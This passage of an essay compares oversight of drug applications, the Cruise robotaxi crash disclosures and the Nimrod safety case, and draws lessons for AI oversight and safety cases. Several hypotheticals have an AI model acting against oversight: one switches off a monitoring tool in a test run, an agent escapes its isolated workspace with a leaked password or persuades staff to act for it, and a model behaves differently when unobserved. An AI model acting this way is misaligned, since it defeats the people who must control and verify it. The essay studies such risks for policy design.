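The format lets reviewers start with a short document and look at more detail where they have doubts. The clinical overview in part 2 should be about 30 pages long, and the clinical summary that supports it is usually 50 to 400. If the overview calls dizziness "mild and infrequent", a reviewer can check the combined figures in the summary, then the trial report in part 5, then the data on the patients who felt dizzy. The company writes the overview and has an incentive to make it flattering, but it must also submit the evidence reviewers need to check it.

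Since 2017 the FDA has required companies to send new drug applications electronically in this format. Each document has a fixed place in the file, and a machine-readable list shows whether a later document adds to an earlier one or replaces it. A reviewer who returns to the application can see which documents are new, but not necessarily which sentences the company changed.

The patient data follow standards too. CDISC, a non-profit organisation, defines the tables, so every company puts a patient's age under the same column name and enters side effects in the same kind of table. The FDA has required CDISC standards for trials that began after 17 December 2016. An FDA analyst can reuse a program from one application on the next without first working out what each company meant by its column headings.

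### Doing the sums again

FDA statisticians use these data to repeat the company's main analyses and to try others. In a hypothetical trial, 500 patients take the blood-pressure drug and 500 take a placebo, an inactive pill. Fifty people in the first group drop out, many because of side effects, and ten drop out of the second. The company counts only those who finished:

- Drug: 300 of 450 reached a healthy blood pressure, or 66.7%.
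- Placebo: 290 of 490 did, or 59.2%.

The drug appears to raise the success rate by 7.5 percentage points. If the FDA instead counts everyone who dropped out as a failure, the success rates are 60% (300 of 500) and 58% (290 of 500), and the advantage shrinks to two points. Both calculations are honest, and which one is right depends partly on why people dropped out. But an overseer who saw only the company's percentages could not do the second calculation.

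Sometimes the tables are not enough either. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA medical officer, went through individual case report forms from a large trial of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug the agency had approved years before. He reported at least a dozen cases in which patients taking the drug seemed to have had serious heart problems missing from the trial's totals. Researchers at Duke University later re-examined the trial and got results close to the original ones, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. With raw records, a sceptical reader can raise a specific objection and others can test it, even if it may not change the result.

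The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has mostly relied on companies' own analyses, and began a pilot scheme for patient-level data only in 2022.

FDA reviewers also send the company questions throughout the review, and inspectors visit some of the trial sites. The textbook chapter *Regulatory Submission* reports that a standard review usually takes 10 to 12 months. The FDA can refuse approval if the company has not provided "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies, or if the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

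### Refusing to begin

According to eCFR, section 314.101 of Title 21 lets the FDA refuse to file a drug application that is not in the required form, or that on its face lacks required information. Filing means accepting the application for full review. The FDA makes this decision within 60 days, and its draft guidance describes the test as whether the application is "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review". The agency's refuse-to-file policy also covers "inadequately organized applications" that would prevent a timely and complete review, according to a passage reproduced in The FDA Group's *Preventing FDA Refuse-to-File Decisions for NDAs, ANDAs, and BLAs*.

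*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examines how the agency used its power to refuse to file drug applications from 2008 to 2017. The four researchers all worked at the FDA, so they could read letters that the agency does not normally release. The agency refused to file 98 (4%) of 2,475 applications for new drugs or new uses of existing ones. Some applications received two refusal letters, for a total of 103.

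Of the 644 reasons given in the letters, 100 concerned the application's organisation or legal form and 544 were scientific or technical. In nearly half the letters, the FDA cited deficiencies in the evidence that the drug worked, and in more than a third it cited deficiencies in the evidence on safety. The FDA therefore used the power mostly against applications that left things out, rather than those that were poorly organised. The count does not show how many applications the FDA refused for poor organisation alone, or how many companies organised their applications better because they knew the agency could reject them.

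A refusal is a serious setback for the company. Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98 refused applications, after a median of about six months. The FDA had approved 38 of those by July 2019, typically more than two years after the original submission. A company can also insist on a full review despite the refusal, but none of the four that did so won approval.

The study offers little evidence that applicants were trying to confuse anyone. In 27 of the letters, the FDA noted that the company had failed to follow earlier advice, most often about the design of its trials. That looks more like haste or optimism than concealment, since the agency would send back a confusing application, which would only delay the applicant. In the number game, by contrast, a confusing report could get the sender a better guess.

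The public learned much less than the companies did. Companies disclosed 16 of the 103 letters and mentioned at least one of the FDA's reasons for 11 of them. They revealed 35 of the 644 reasons, and none published a full letter. Companies whose shares traded in the United States disclosed a third of their letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35. The FDA later posted 29 letters, partly redacted, but only after approving the drugs, and 66 remained secret.

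In 2025 the FDA began publishing many of its "complete response letters", which reject applications after a full review. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, argued for wider disclosure that could lead to the release of refuse-to-file letters too. But in November 2026, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency seemed to have stopped publishing even the complete response letters.

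### Making the applicant pay for the reading

The FDA can ask for so much partly because applicants pay for people to read it. Under a 1992 law, a company pays a fee when it submits an application. In 2016 the fee for an application with clinical data was $2,374,200, and it has since risen above $4 million. If the FDA refuses to file the application, it keeps a quarter of the fee and charges the full amount again when the company resubmits. At the 2016 rate, a company whose application was refused lost about $594,000, on top of the cost of fixing it. The commenters on air-pollution rules that Wagner describes paid nothing for the agency to read their submissions.

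Fees from drug companies provide about two-thirds of the FDA's budget for human drugs, and critics say this makes the agency dependent on the companies it regulates. Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2025) explains that each renewal follows months of negotiation between the agency and industry, which also produces "performance goals" for the agency. The current programme expires in September 2027. In the latest talks, the FDA proposed higher fees for companies that run their earliest human trials abroad, and industry representatives strongly objected.

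The fee a company pays the FDA does not depend on the verdict, and a company seeking US approval cannot take its application to a more lenient regulator. An AI developer that hires its own auditor can choose a more lenient one, so the FDA is better protected against pressure to go easy on the companies that pay it. The review deadlines are a more plausible weakness. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but if Carpenter was right, some reviewers may have cut their reviews short.

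Money also does not guarantee enough reviewers. The US health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, then began to rehire some. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026.

### What the Tamiflu files contained

Outsiders do not have the FDA's access to trial data. Governments stockpiled the influenza drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, partly because they believed it prevented complications and hospital admissions. Doctors who wanted to check this had to rely mainly on journal articles. Researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found that much of the evidence had never been published in a journal.

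After the reviewers updated their review in 2009, Roche promised them "full study reports" for ten treatment trials. Eight of the ten had never been published, according to the protocol for the next review. The reviewers calculated that 60% of the patient data from the large treatment trials was missing from the published record. They decided to stop using journal articles and work from clinical study reports, the long accounts of each trial that companies prepare for regulators.

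A journal article is usually around ten pages long, while a clinical study report can run to thousands, with the trial's original plan, later changes to it, the planned statistical methods, and details of individual patients and side effects. The article on one well-known Tamiflu trial stated that there had been no serious side effects related to the drug, and the article on another did not mention serious side effects. The full reports on the two trials listed several, including three that investigators had classed as possibly related to Tamiflu. The Cochrane researchers could also examine the trials' methods more closely in the full reports, and they downgraded many reassuring ratings they had based on shorter documents.

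Getting the complete reports took a long media campaign. The Oxford centre CEBM records that all 107 became public on 9 April 2014, more than four years after Roche's promise. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) covered 46 trials of Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, using more than 160,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one person reading full-time would need nearly three years. British public research money funded the work, though the companies already knew what their trials contained.

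Jefferson and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours. According to the Science Media Centre's *Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza* (2014), the study reports only weakly supported other claims for the drugs. Roche defended its data and, in Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, called the review's methods "often unclear and inappropriate". A Roche-funded 2015 reanalysis of patient-level data, however, found fewer hospital admissions among people with confirmed influenza. Access to the full record moved the dispute from what the trials had found to how to analyse them, which outsiders could at least debate.

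The FDA had been more cautious from early on. Its approved label said that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. The review system had worked fairly well for the people inside it, while doctors outside it depended on a partial record. Until 2014, the obstacle for those doctors was missing information, and only then did it become the volume of information. It is hard to say how deliberate the omission was. Roche had a commercial interest in favourable articles, but drug trials, including some run by universities, often went unpublished in those years.

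### Elsa, the FDA's reading assistant

At a conference in May 2026, FDA officials said that staff had previously spent about half their time gathering information for reviews (Turow, 2026, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*). The agency hopes language models will do more of this work. In June 2025 it launched Elsa, an AI assistant that summarises documents, compares drug labels and writes code for databases.

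Reports of mistakes followed within weeks. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) relays a CNN investigation in which three employees said Elsa had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said. Another told CNN, as quoted by Futurism, that staying vigilant wasted a lot of extra time. The health department replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former staff, some of whom had never used the current version. The commissioner said he had not heard these concerns. The employees' accounts are anonymous, describe an early version, and give no error rate.

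Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, said in RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate* (2025) that the tool could not invent things when it worked from a set of documents and had to cite them. Otherwise, he said, it could invent things like any other language model. Citations make an invented study easy to catch. They help less when the tool misreads a real study, and not at all when it skips a page that matters, because the reviewer has no citation to follow.

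Use of the tools grew quickly anyway. In December 2025 the FDA offered its staff AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, for work that included reviewing applications. Use was voluntary, and more than 70% of staff used Elsa, according to the FDA. By April 2026 the health secretary was telling Congress that over 90% of FDA reviewers used AI, according to Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*. The next month the agency released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combined more than 40 of its data systems. Staff no longer had to find and upload each document.

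That should make facts easier to find, especially in old scanned files that Elsa can now make searchable, but judging those facts is harder. Steven Musser, a senior FDA official, warned at the same conference that AI tools do not weigh the quality of evidence. A tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without indicating that the three were the better studies. Its answers can also vary from one query to the next. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) adds that a mistake in a shared system can spread through several stages of a review, and that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence may lose the skill to notice such mistakes.

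The FDA says its experts verify the tool's inputs and outputs at every stage. It has also built a system for testing answers against its own data. Both take staff time, which the agency is short of. Walsh and the commissioner who promoted Elsa have since left. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that it is unclear who now leads the work, though the acting commissioner called AI a top priority.

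Companies have begun to adapt too. Turow, a lawyer who advises them, suggests running an application through AI before filing it, to find what the FDA's tools are likely to flag. The company could then fix a real gap, or only reword the sentence that drew attention to it, as some companies did in their annual reports.

### What an AI overseer could borrow

An AI overseer could adopt several of these practices without deciding what counts as a safe model. It could fix the order of the documents, so that readers always find the safeguards used in a test in the same place. It could also ask for the records behind each percentage, with one row per test run giving the exact model version, the safeguards switched on, the output and the score. An evaluator could then put back the runs that the developer had excluded and recalculate the failure rate, as in the blood-pressure example. Fees from developers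 could pay the evaluators, preferably through a common fund, so that no developer picked its own reviewer.

Drug reviewers, however, know roughly what they are looking for. A blood-pressure drug has to lower blood pressure, and specialists agree on how to measure its effect against a placebo. Nobody has an equally accepted measure of whether a general-purpose AI model is safe, and the same model may tutor a child or write code for a power company. Developers could all fill in the same template and still run tests that cannot be compared. A strict format might even keep tests in use after they have stopped being informative for newer models.

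Drugs also change slowly. The molecule in the trial is the one on sale years later, while an AI developer may release several models within a year and alter a model's safeguards between releases. *RFK Jr.'s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* describes two of the FDA's fastest recent reviews, cancer-drug approvals in 2026 that took about 45 and 55 days, and neither was for a completely new drug. A ten-month review of an AI model might end after the developer had replaced it. An overseer could limit its review to what had changed since the last version, if it could trust the developer's account of the changes.

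Refusal to file works mainly because companies can't sell a new drug before it is approved. When the FDA sends back a disorganised application, the company loses months of sales, so it has a strong reason to write a better one. If an AI overseer sent back a disorganised file for a model already in use, the developer would lose little, and the overseer would know less about the model. The overseer would need another penalty that grew with the delay, such as a daily fine or a limit on new customers.

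## The Cruise robotaxi crash and evidence shown without explanation

After a serious crash in San Francisco in October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise relied on a 45-second video to inform its regulators. Its staff did not mention the worst thing in the video, a Cruise car dragging an injured woman along the road. The FDA, by contrast, requires a drug company to submit both its raw data and a written account of what the data show.

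Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator, along with an analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They did not interview the regulators, so most of what follows about the meetings comes from one side.

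### Twenty feet

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered the crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at about 19 miles an hour and stopped. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided this second collision either.

The stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then set off again with the woman underneath, reached 7.7 miles an hour and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had wrongly classed the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over rather than make an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but the software did not recognise this because of a mistake in its map. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without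 investigating.

The Nissan driver fled, and early news stories left the Nissan out and blamed Cruise. Cruise executives spent much of the night trying to correct those stories. They had good grounds to dispute the blame for the first few seconds of the crash, but Cruise's own system was responsible for the dragging.

### What Cruise knew before the meetings

A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved, and the pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in a 77-person Slack channel that the car had driven forward after the collision. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under the car at the time, and Wood replied that he believed so.

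More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., where staff discussed the dragging. During the meeting, the chief operating officer told chief executive Kyle Vogt and other leaders about the movement. The full video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45.

Some staff may have known sooner. Cruise's notes from an earlier internal review quote a remote-assistance worker as saying "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel learned of this worker, and of a colleague who had seen the car pulling over, after Cruise had announced layoffs of about a quarter of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

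Not everyone who spoke for the company knew about the dragging. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he did not know about it when he went into a meeting with regulators at 11:30 a.m. Prashanthi Raman, a vice president for government affairs, said the same about her first meeting that morning, although the attendance list for the 6:00 a.m. meeting includes her.

### Playing the video and waiting for questions

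Cruise staff planned to play the full video to officials and answer whatever they asked. Several employees described this approach as letting the video speak for itself.

They met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, at 10:30 a.m. In a preparatory meeting, the deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had written an answer in case anyone asked about it. Wood played the video two or three times from his home computer, but it kept freezing or going blank. He paused it once to take questions and did not restart it. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again". Notes on the report by the programmer Dan Luu, which transcribe some of Cruise's internal documents, show that the prepared answer was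 later labelled "[Not discussed]".

NHTSA's officials may also have left with a false impression. Someone at the meeting said that a car should never move while a person was trapped under it. Cruise employees disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said this first. The remark was probably about the rescue, when emergency workers told Cruise to keep the car still, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved.

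An hour later Cruise met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended said that Wood played the full video, again with connection problems, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer did not settle which account was right. Quinn Emanuel thinks that he probably played the full version, but that the officials may well have been unable to see the dragging.

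On 10 October the DMV asked for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer video from only six of them, leaving out the angles that showed the dragging most clearly. Internal messages attributed the format to technical problems. An official objected that this was not the video the DMV had seen and asked for "the 9 camera view", which Cruise uploaded that day. The official's objection and request suggest that the DMV had seen nine-camera footage on 3 October, but they do not show which version. According to Luu's notes, two shorter clips without the dragging also had nine views.

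The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services, heard about the crash by telephone. Cruise's representative says that he offered to show the video and that the CPUC analyst declined. The analyst stated in a sworn declaration that the representative made no such offer. Internal messages from before the dispute support the representative's account, but they also come from Cruise.

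At the last meeting of the day, with San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, the video played without trouble this time, perhaps half a dozen times. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed it was. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning".

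### "We gave them the full video"

Cruise's defence amounts to three claims: it gave regulators the full video, the video showed the dragging, and anyone watching would notice it. If all three are true, the regulators had the information they needed.

The first premise is true of the city officials and of NHTSA, which received a copy at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October. The DMV got a copy only on 13 October, and the CPUC only on 19 October. In a blog post on 24 October, Vogt wrote that Cruise had shared information with all three regulators shortly after the crash, "including the full video". This was untrue of the CPUC even by Cruise's account of the telephone call.

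The video shows the dragging, without sound and in one of its nine panes, but not why the car moved. Before its meeting, NHTSA had asked how Cruise controlled the car after the impact and whether the system could tell that someone was trapped. A regulator deciding whether hundreds of similar cars should stay on the road needs to know about the side-impact error, which no camera recorded. Cruise explained the error in one sentence in January 2024, when it announced the release of the Quinn Emanuel report.

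Whether people noticed the dragging depended on who was watching as well as on the connection. The city officials saw it, and NHTSA's staff found it in their copy. But Raman said she noticed the car move again in her first meeting and missed the dragging. Bleich watched the DMV's officials rather than the screen, and some employees recalled that officials, shocked at seeing the woman injured, did not watch all of the video. Cruise's summaries also directed attention to the Nissan, so an official might reasonably have thought the important part was over.

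The argument is weaker still because Cruise staff knew that the regulators had missed the dragging. According to Luu's transcription, Fenrick wrote to Raman minutes after the DMV meeting that her "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved". Finding the dragging in a working copy of the video took less than a minute, and Cruise could have told the DMV about it with one phone call. The DMV eventually learned of it from another government agency.

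### The written reports

NHTSA also required a written report within a day of the crash and an update on the tenth day. On the report form, the agency asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed the first report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending the video. The report described both collisions but omitted the dragging.

The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging. Fenrick did know and, according to Luu's notes, approved the draft. For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, misunderstood a reply about the woman's medical condition, and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

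Some Cruise employees believed the form only required them to describe the collision itself, and pointed out that NHTSA had the video. NHTSA agreed in its *Consent Order* with Cruise that the video arrived before the first report, but still treated both reports as violations. This seems right, because an official comparing crashes from the written descriptions would have taken this one for a collision that another driver caused. A written description also commits the company to a version of events that a regulator can check against the video.

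### What each penalty was for

| Date | Authority | Sanction | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV | Immediate suspension of driverless permits | The car's unsafe response to the crash, and Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement on 3 October |
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding complete information for 15 days |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | One-day and ten-day reports that left out the dragging |
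| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | Giving NHTSA a false record, with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation |

The CPUC charged the maximum of $7,500 for each day, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. NBC Bay Area reported that the company's permit to carry passengers remained suspended, and SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation.

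NHTSA's order also required regular reports on Cruise's operations and safety measures for at least two years. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced its agreement with Cruise in a statement, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The office can still prosecute if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms. Both federal penalties were for the written reports rather than the video that failed to play.

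The three fines total $2,112,500, about a quarter of the $8 million that SFist says Cruise paid the injured woman. The suspension probably damaged the business more than the fines did. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled all 950 of its cars. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Claims Journal (2024).

### Did Cruise mean to hide it?

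Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that employees intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The firm's best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would probably not have sent the video to NHTSA on the same day and played it to city officials.

This is persuasive about the plan for the meetings but much less so about the silence afterwards. One interviewee recalled hearing second-hand that a participant in the DMV meeting had said "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied that relief does not prove an earlier intention to deceive. That is fair, but employees who were relieved that a regulator had missed something and then said nothing had at least failed to correct it when they could.

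Cruise was less truthful with journalists. Its communications staff kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even though senior members of the team knew it had moved again. The staff also showed reporters a clip that left out the dragging, because they believed Cruise owed the press less than it owed regulators. None of the penalties were for these statements.

Ten months after the Quinn Emanuel report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that included intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. This is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. Part of the difference is that the charge concerned Cruise's written report, while the firm's main argument concerned the video. A company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission is limited evidence of what any employee was thinking. The prosecutors' announcement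 does not name anyone who decided to leave out the dragging.

### A duty to point out the worst known fact

An AI developer could fail an overseer in the same way, but with far more material. Suppose it gives an evaluator the logs of 10,000 test runs, and in one of them the model switched off a monitoring tool. The developer's engineers spent a morning discussing that run, but nobody mentions it to the evaluator. If the developer's only duty is to hand over its data, it has complied. A duty to point out the worst known fact would require it to identify the run and explain in writing what happened. The evaluator would still need the logs to check the explanation and look for failures the developer had missed.

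Such a duty would be harder to enforce than a demand for files, because people can honestly disagree about which fact is worst. On the night of the crash, Cruise's leaders thought the most important fact was that the Nissan had hit the woman first. A regulator could instead require developers to report every safety failure that staff had raised with senior management, since raising one usually leaves a record. But managers might then discourage staff from raising failures at all.

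The duty would also have to cover what the company knows, not just what the person filling in the form knows. Otherwise a developer could assign the form to someone who had not been told the damaging facts. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve each crash report. Lawmakers could add a similar requirement to the incident-reporting duties in AI laws.

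The Cruise crash happened on a public street, so the company could not control the story for long. Firefighters had freed the woman, a bystander's video was on social media, and a city politician told a Forbes reporter about the dragging within two days. When a model misbehaves in a developer's private test, there may be no outside witness to contradict an incomplete account.

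## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to AI models

In several British industries, a company that runs a dangerous operation must write a safety case, which explains why the operation is safe enough and gives evidence for it. Cruise, by contrast, played its regulators a video and left them to work out what it meant. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which guides operators of British military aircraft, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A document that its readers cannot understand does not meet this definition.

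### Claims, arguments and evidence

The writer starts with a top claim and supports it with narrower claims until each one is narrow enough to test. The evidence is the test results, logs and records behind each narrow claim. The argument explains why that evidence is good enough, and why the narrow claims together establish the top one.

Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to write code for its payment system overnight, with nobody watching:

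| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The agent is very unlikely to cause a serious payment failure |
| Supporting claim 1 | The agent cannot reach the live payment system |
| Evidence for claim 1 | Testers told the agent to break out of its isolated workspace 2,000 times, and it failed 1,999 times |
| Supporting claim 2 | Staff catch harmful code before the bank uses it |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Managers planted 200 faulty changes, and staff caught 196 |
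| Argument | The agent could do damage directly or through the code it writes, and the two claims cover both |
| Counter-evidence | In the remaining test of claim 1, the agent found an old password in a log file and got in |

The counter-evidence contradicts the first claim, so the bank must remove the password and test again, or settle for a weaker claim. A less obvious problem with the second claim is that the planted faults may have been easier to spot than the agent's own. The argument also omits a third route, in which the agent might persuade an employee to change the live system on its behalf. More tests of the two existing claims would not cover this route. A reader who received only the 2,000 test logs could easily miss it, since it would not appear in them.

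### How the Nimrod was lost

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew reported a fire warning in the bomb bay, and within minutes the aircraft exploded, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

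He concluded that fuel had probably overflowed from a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a compartment containing a very hot air duct. The valve and the duct were both working as designed, so an engineer who inspected each part separately would have found nothing wrong. Finding the danger required considering the parts together, which is the purpose of a safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had one for the Nimrod.

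The defence company BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases from 2001. A project team at the ministry did the third, and the technology firm QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work cost £400,000. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the people who flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss had no part in it, and that very few of them knew the safety case existed. They could have seen all of it only on one computer terminal at a BAE site.

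They could have corrected several statements about the compartment where the fire began, which the Military Aviation Authority lists in its manual:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had equipment to detect and put out a fire | It had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | They used it routinely throughout a flight |
| Insulation reduced the danger from the hot pipes | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
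| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

If the last estimate applied to a whole aircraft, a fleet of about 3,000 Nimrods flying continuously would have had one leak a fortnight on average.

### Forty per cent of the hazards left open

BAE left 40% of the hazards it had identified "open" (unresolved) and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the reports contained only a vague recommendation of further work.

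The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened next. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave later said they signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone who had not been properly briefed, asked no intelligent questions, and signed without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

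The file therefore contained the fact that should have stopped the sign-off. A reader only had to look up the status of the hazards, which would have taken far less effort than following the air-pollution rules that Wagner studied. The public-interest groups in her study ran out of money for reading, but QinetiQ's job was to advise on this document. Organising the document better might have helped a little, but not if people never opened the reports. It also could not have revealed the danger from the overflowing valve, which the safety case missed.

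### Which faults were deliberate

In the executive summary, Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately kept its customer from learning how many hazards were still open or unclassified. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* quotes his finding that one BAE manager was prepared to let the customer receive "a deliberately misleading impression" of how complete the work was. Another BAE manager wanted to deliver an impressive-looking set of reports on time. When the ministry's own safety manager realised he had overlooked important issues, he covered over his mistakes instead of telling his superiors.

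The missed valve and the wrong leak rate were probably careless errors, unlike the concealment, which was deliberate. Almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to record what they already believed. Haddon-Cave thought BAE's managers shared this assumption. If he was right, they did not think they were concealing a deadly fault when they concealed the unfinished work.

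BAE never quite accepted the finding that it had misled its customer. In BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company took full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly, but did not mention deception. Two weeks later, its chairman told a public meeting that the review had interviewed only 19 BAE officials, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by Campaign Against Arms Trade, a long-standing opponent of BAE. The remark does not rebut the finding, because a few people at a handover meeting are enough to mislead a customer.

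### The "thud factor" and SHAPED

Haddon-Cave thought many other military safety cases had the same faults. Outside consultants wrote them for large sums, sometimes without ever having seen the aircraft, and the files were long, repetitive and obscurely worded. He attributed some of the length to "invoice justification" and to a wish for a "thud factor", the noise a heavy report makes on a desk. Consultants who pad a report for these reasons do so deliberately, to justify a fee and impress the customer, but they may also hide hazards without intending to.

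He also objected that the documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and that their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for ways in which it might not be. Auditors mostly checked that the writers had followed the right process. Lord Cullen, a judge, had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. One came from a former inspector, who said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

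Diagrams did not necessarily help. Engineers often draw a safety case in goal structuring notation, a chart with the main claim in a box at the top and lines running down to the evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen charts yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". In Hakenes and Schnabel's theory of bank supervision, a supervisor approves an argument to avoid admitting confusion, and an aircraft safety manager faced with a huge chart would be tempted to do the same.

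He still called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would stop presuming safety, and recommended six qualities with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. "Home-grown" meant that the regulator and the armed services, rather than industry, should write the case, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. "Document-lite" meant one concise case for each type of aircraft, backed by a single register of risks.

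In a statement that December, also headed *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. But the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator the ministry set up in 2010 in response to the review, later found that safety cases were "all too often" just a store of evidence, with nothing connecting it to the claim. The authority's manual on making better safety cases is 48 pages long.

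### Four ways to argue that an AI model is safe

Researchers brought the idea to advanced AI in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, proposed that developers justify training or releasing a model with four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the model might be able to, but safeguards would stop it.
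- **Trustworthiness:** the model could do it despite the safeguards, but it would not.
- **Deference:** for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge that the model is safe.

The bank in the example uses a control argument for both supporting claims. Each type of argument needs different evidence. A developer can support an inability argument by showing that the model failed a series of tasks, provided that it was trying to succeed. Trustworthiness is harder to support, because a model that behaves well in every test might behave differently when it can tell that nobody is testing it.

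Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, began working on safety cases the same year. Its researchers helped write a template for arguing that a model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. A developer would break the claim into specific attack scenarios, choose tasks to represent each one, and report how the model did on them. These were outlines of possible arguments, and nobody had yet had to defend one for a real release.

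### What developers have published

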